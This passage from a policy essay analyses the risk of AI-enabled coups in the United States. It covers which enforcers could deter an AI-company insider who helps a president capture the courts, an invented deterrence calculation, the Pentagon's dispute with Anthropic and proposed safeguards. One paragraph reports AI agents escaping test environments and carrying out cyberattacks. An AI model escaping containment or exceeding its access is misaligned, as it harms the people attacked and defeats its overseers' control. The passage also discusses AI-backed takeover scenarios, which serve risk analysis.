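The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, also objected that other people could use powerful AI to stop a takeover. Forethought accepts that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had similar systems, so its argument depends on a large and lasting gap between the best systems and the rest. Forethought expects such a gap because costs are rising, because AI may speed up its own development, and because a government might merge the leading companies' work into one project. In late 2026 several American companies were still competing, so an opposition party could probably rent systems close to those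 a president's staff used.

The leaders in the earlier cases also did well without AI, and they rarely lacked clever legal arguments. Better arguments would not have done much for Poland's Law and Justice party, which needed a president who would refuse to swear in judges, or for Nayib Bukele, who needed the votes of 64 deputies.

Davidson puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, a figure he calls "very made up". He reached it by supposing two uncertain steps, each with a chance of roughly 40 percent, which gives 16 percent. He then wondered whether it should be higher because the danger could come from either the government or a company. We can infer little from the estimate beyond the fact that a researcher who has studied the risk takes it seriously.

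### Who could act against an insider

Several bodies could punish an AI insider in the United States, but the president controls the most powerful of them.

| Enforcer | Main threat | The president's control |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Prison | Can dismiss its leaders and pardon federal crimes |
| FTC and SEC | Civil penalties and orders | Can dismiss FTC commissioners, and very probably the SEC's |
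| State attorneys general and local prosecutors | Prison under state law, civil penalties | Cannot dismiss them or pardon state crimes |
| Private plaintiffs | Damages | None |
| European Commission | Fines on the company | None, though he can threaten tariffs |

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states each sued OpenAI in their own courts, accusing it of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety and endangering young users. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they want penalties, damages and a ban on OpenAI developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. None of the allegations has been proven.

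Most of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI are Republicans, so belonging to the president's party did not stop them. Florida, also under a Republican, had sued in June and named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* quotes Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, saying of federal legislation that "we are not going to hold our breath". But protecting children is popular in both parties, and a Republican attorney general might be much less willing to pursue an executive for helping a Republican president.

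The newer AI laws would probably not cover helping a president get around a term limit. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. Both laws mainly address mass casualties and enormous financial damage, so state prosecutors would probably have to rely on older laws against bribery or hacking.

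The president can also attack state laws, even if he can't attack the people who enforce them. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress could go further and override those laws, but overriding a state's ordinary criminal law would be much harder to justify.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company pays these fines, not its executives. The fines cover models on the European market, but an insider might help a leader with a system the company never released.

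Private plaintiffs have brought dozens of cases against OpenAI, several over suicides or acts of violence. They can sue because they or their relatives suffered a particular injury. A judge whose email an insider hacked would have a comparable claim, but a citizen who merely lives under a captured court has none.

### Washington and the AI companies in 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest evidence of what can happen to an AI company that refuses the executive. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model, Claude, to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which lets the government stop contractors from using its products in defense work. He issued the formal decision four days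 later, on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

The government had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal court in California ruled one designation invalid and found that it unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The law firm adds that the government "only had to win once", and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

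The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and might change the model to stop it from doing national security work. The judges didn't doubt the company's good intentions but said the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Trump nominated both judges in the majority and George H. W. Bush nominated the dissenting judge. The ruling does not keep Anthropic out of the rest of the federal government.

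Seventeen former national security officials asked the full court to reconsider. They argued that Hegseth had decided first and found reasons later, and that the ruling would let this and future administrations punish "any company that falls out of favor". They served under presidents of both parties, although the best known, such as Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, worked for Democrats.

Morse (2026) thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably take Anthropic's case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). On 18 November, the administration opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

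The Pentagon's worry was reasonable, and Forethought also warns about suppliers that can secretly change how a military system behaves. However, Forethought recommends using several suppliers and independent audits to deal with this danger, and it wants contracts that let companies veto particularly dangerous uses. The designation punished Anthropic for insisting on roughly that kind of limit. An insider at another company could conclude that refusing the president would hurt their company even if it won in court.

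The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies seems at first to show that the government still enforces the law against them. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency opened the investigation in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. In October the agency subpoenaed both companies. It wants documents on the incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and plans to question top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

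But Andrew Ferguson, who leads the FTC, also sits on the White House's AI task force, and President Trump can dismiss him. Trump could therefore end the investigation, or offer to end it. It is too early to tell whether he will. The FTC has not said whether it found any violation, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). If it later drops the companies that pleased Trump and pursues the others on similar evidence, that would be a sign of selective enforcement.

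The day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, the heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised at the White House to let outsiders audit their models. Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Власти США пошли в наступление* (2026) notes that the promise has no legal force. Audits could still expose an insider's misconduct, but nobody could punish a company merely for refusing one.

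AI companies and their executives have also spent heavily on politics. In 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favor AI regulation. The FTC subpoenaed both companies, so Brockman's gift did not keep OpenAI from being investigated. Whether it will help OpenAI later is unknown.

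### An invented calculation

Suppose an insider uses his company's best system to hack judges' email for a president who wants to control the courts. The calculation below applies Becker's formula, with punishment measured in years of prison. All the numbers are invented.

- **Federal case:** 0.5 (detection) × 0.6 (charge) × 0.7 (conviction) × 20 years = 4.2 years.
- **State case:** 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 10 years = 0.6 years.

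The total is 4.8 years, assuming that he would serve two sentences one after the other.

If the president protects him, no federal prosecutor will charge him during that presidency. He could still be charged later if the president leaves before the limitation period ends (probability 0.6) and he has no pardon by then (probability 0.3). The federal figure therefore falls to 4.2 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.76 years. The state figure stays at 0.6 years, so the total is about 1.4 years, 72 percent less than before.

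The result depends heavily on the pardon:

| Chance of a pardon | Federal | State | Total | State share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.52 | 0.6 | 3.12 | 19% |
| 50% | 1.26 | 0.6 | 1.86 | 32% |
| 70% | 0.76 | 0.6 | 1.36 | 44% |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 70% |
| Certain | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100% |

The alliance raises the state case's share of total deterrence from an eighth to 44 percent, and that share passes half once the chance of a pardon exceeds about 76 percent. Enforcers outside the president's reach then provide most of the remaining deterrence, even though they are no stronger than before.

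They may become weaker, because state prosecutors often depend on evidence that federal investigators collect. If the insider's ally stops those investigators, and this halves the chance that a state detects the crime, the total falls to about 1.1 years.

The president may also turn on the insider. Because the president knows what the insider did, a quarrel might raise the chances of detection and of a charge to 0.9 each and end any hope of a pardon. The federal figure would then be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 20 = 11.3 years. A 20 percent chance of such a quarrel raises the insider's overall total from 1.4 years to about 3.5. At roughly 33 percent, the total reaches 4.8 years, and the alliance no longer makes him any safer.

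Nobody knows how likely a quarrel is, because no one has counted how often business allies fall out of favor. The president might also hesitate to prosecute a man who could testify about the hacking. But Viktor Orbán ruined Lajos Simicska simply by cutting off his contracts, and a president could do the same to an AI company.

### The insider's interest in keeping the leader

An insider who has already broken the law for a president has a reason to help him stay in office. If the chance that the president leaves in time for a prosecution drops from 0.6 to 0.3, the insider's risk of federal prosecution halves. The help the insider can offer, such as better propaganda or another hack, may be the same kind that created this risk.

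A pardon removes most of this incentive, because the insider no longer has to fear the next administration's federal prosecutors. A president who wants continued help therefore does better to promise a pardon than to grant it, since he can't take it back once the insider has accepted it. He may wait until his last day in office to grant it, and the insider runs the risk that the president dies, suddenly loses power or forgets him before then.

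Severe punishment can make the problem worse. If the sentence in the example were 40 years instead of 20, it would deter more people from committing the first crime, but those who had committed it would have twice as much to lose when the president left. Prosecutors could reduce the danger by offering leniency to the first insider who gives evidence against the others. The Hungarian investor Dániel Jellinek is reportedly seeking such a deal.

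### Would AI speed up capture, or make it unnecessary?

Leaders who captured their top courts mostly had to wait for elections, vacancies or enough votes. Drafting seldom delayed leaders. Romania's cabinet, for example, rewrote its criminal code in an evening. AI can draft a constitutional amendment in minutes, but faster drafting doesn't shorten the wait for elections, vacancies or votes.

More persuasive campaigns might win a leader a few extra points of the vote, which under an electoral system like Hungary's can be enough to secure the seats needed to adopt a new constitution. On AXRP, Davidson recalled two studies in which AI came close to the most persuasive humans. One was a University of Zurich experiment on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Persuading those willing readers is much easier than winning over voters who aren't listening. Davidson also expected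 AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding or mathematics, because political plans take years to show results and are therefore harder to train on.

AI's larger effect could be to reduce the number of people a leader needs. The order to drop the case against Eric Adams became a scandal because prosecutors resigned and explained why. Trump's Justice Department had to find a willing prosecutor, Lindsey Halligan, before it could charge James Comey. If AI did most of the legal work, one willing lawyer could replace an office full of reluctant ones, leaving fewer people to resign. The leader would still need a grand jury for a federal indictment, and two grand juries refused to re-indict Letitia James.

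A leader with military systems loyal to him might not bother to capture the courts. A judgment against him matters only if officials, police and ultimately soldiers act on it. Forethought notes that small forces have carried out successful coups when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. If machines that obeyed only the president replaced soldiers, a hostile supreme court could still rule against him but could not enforce its rulings. The president would then decide who went to prison, so the calculation above would be pointless.

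The insider would be less safe in that country than he might expect. Forethought points out that a ruler with enough loyal AI could replace even his closest allies. He would then no longer have to fear the rebellion that restrains rulers in Boix and Svolik's model. An insider who still controlled the systems would have much more bargaining power, but the ruler would also have more reason to remove him than to remove anyone else.

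### Remedies

The example can also show, roughly, what different remedies are worth. These changes start from the protected insider's 1.36 years:

- **State prosecutors charge twice as often:** 1.96 years.
- **Whistleblowers raise detection from 0.5 to 0.7:** 1.90 years.
- **A longer limitation period raises the chance that the president leaves in time from 0.6 to 0.9:** 1.73 years.
- **All three together:** 3.27 years.

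Even combined, the remedies leave the insider facing about a third less than the 4.8 years he would face without the president's protection. The ranking of the remedies depends on invented numbers. Whatever the numbers, a pardon can cancel the effect of a longer limitation period, which helps only the federal case, while more state charges work even if a pardon is certain.

States could prepare by training their own investigators and preserving evidence early, so that they don't depend on federal agencies. But having more enforcers also raises the chance that a hostile one will bring a bad case. An elected prosecutor in one state might charge an AI executive because the president is unpopular there, and a company would have some reason to complain about 50 different standards.

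Longer limitation periods have a second drawback, which is that they lengthen the time during which the insider wants the president to stay in office. Poland's constitution avoids part of the problem by suspending the period only while political reasons prevent prosecution. Under an American version, someone would have to decide when political reasons had prevented prosecution, and the two parties would probably disagree.

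Whistleblower protection is more attractive because better detection strengthens both the federal and state cases. Forethought recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation. California's law protects some employees of AI companies who report catastrophic dangers, but it may not cover an engineer who sees an executive secretly helping a politician. Reports should also go to someone independent of the president, such as a state attorney general. If AI replaces most of the staff, there may be no engineer to notice, so Forethought also suggests that AI systems alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup.

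Controls that act before harm occurs don't depend on a prosecutor. A company can record how its strongest systems are used, require several people to approve access to models without safeguards, and apply these rules to its chief executive. Governments can buy AI from more than one supplier. Davidson suggested that one company's AI could operate a military robot while a competitor's AI had the power to shut it down.

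These controls need protection too, because a president can press a company to remove them, and the Anthropic dispute suggests that refusing could hurt the company. The former officials warned that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. Congress could require certain safeguards by law so that a company wouldn't have to defend them alone in a contract negotiation.

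Forethought also wants AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help people break it. This would stop an insider from using AI to hack judges' email. It would do less against autocratic legalism, because the leader's actions are often legal. In Hungary in 2012, for example, a law-abiding AI would have followed the constitution that Orbán's party had just written.

Davidson answers that an AI could follow what Supreme Court judges would decide if they were acting in good faith. Filan replied that good faith is hard to define, and Forethought admits that its own proposals for ambiguous cases all have dangers. An AI that ignored a captured court would have to decide for itself that the court was captured, while scholars of these courts often need several years and a list of rulings to agree on that.
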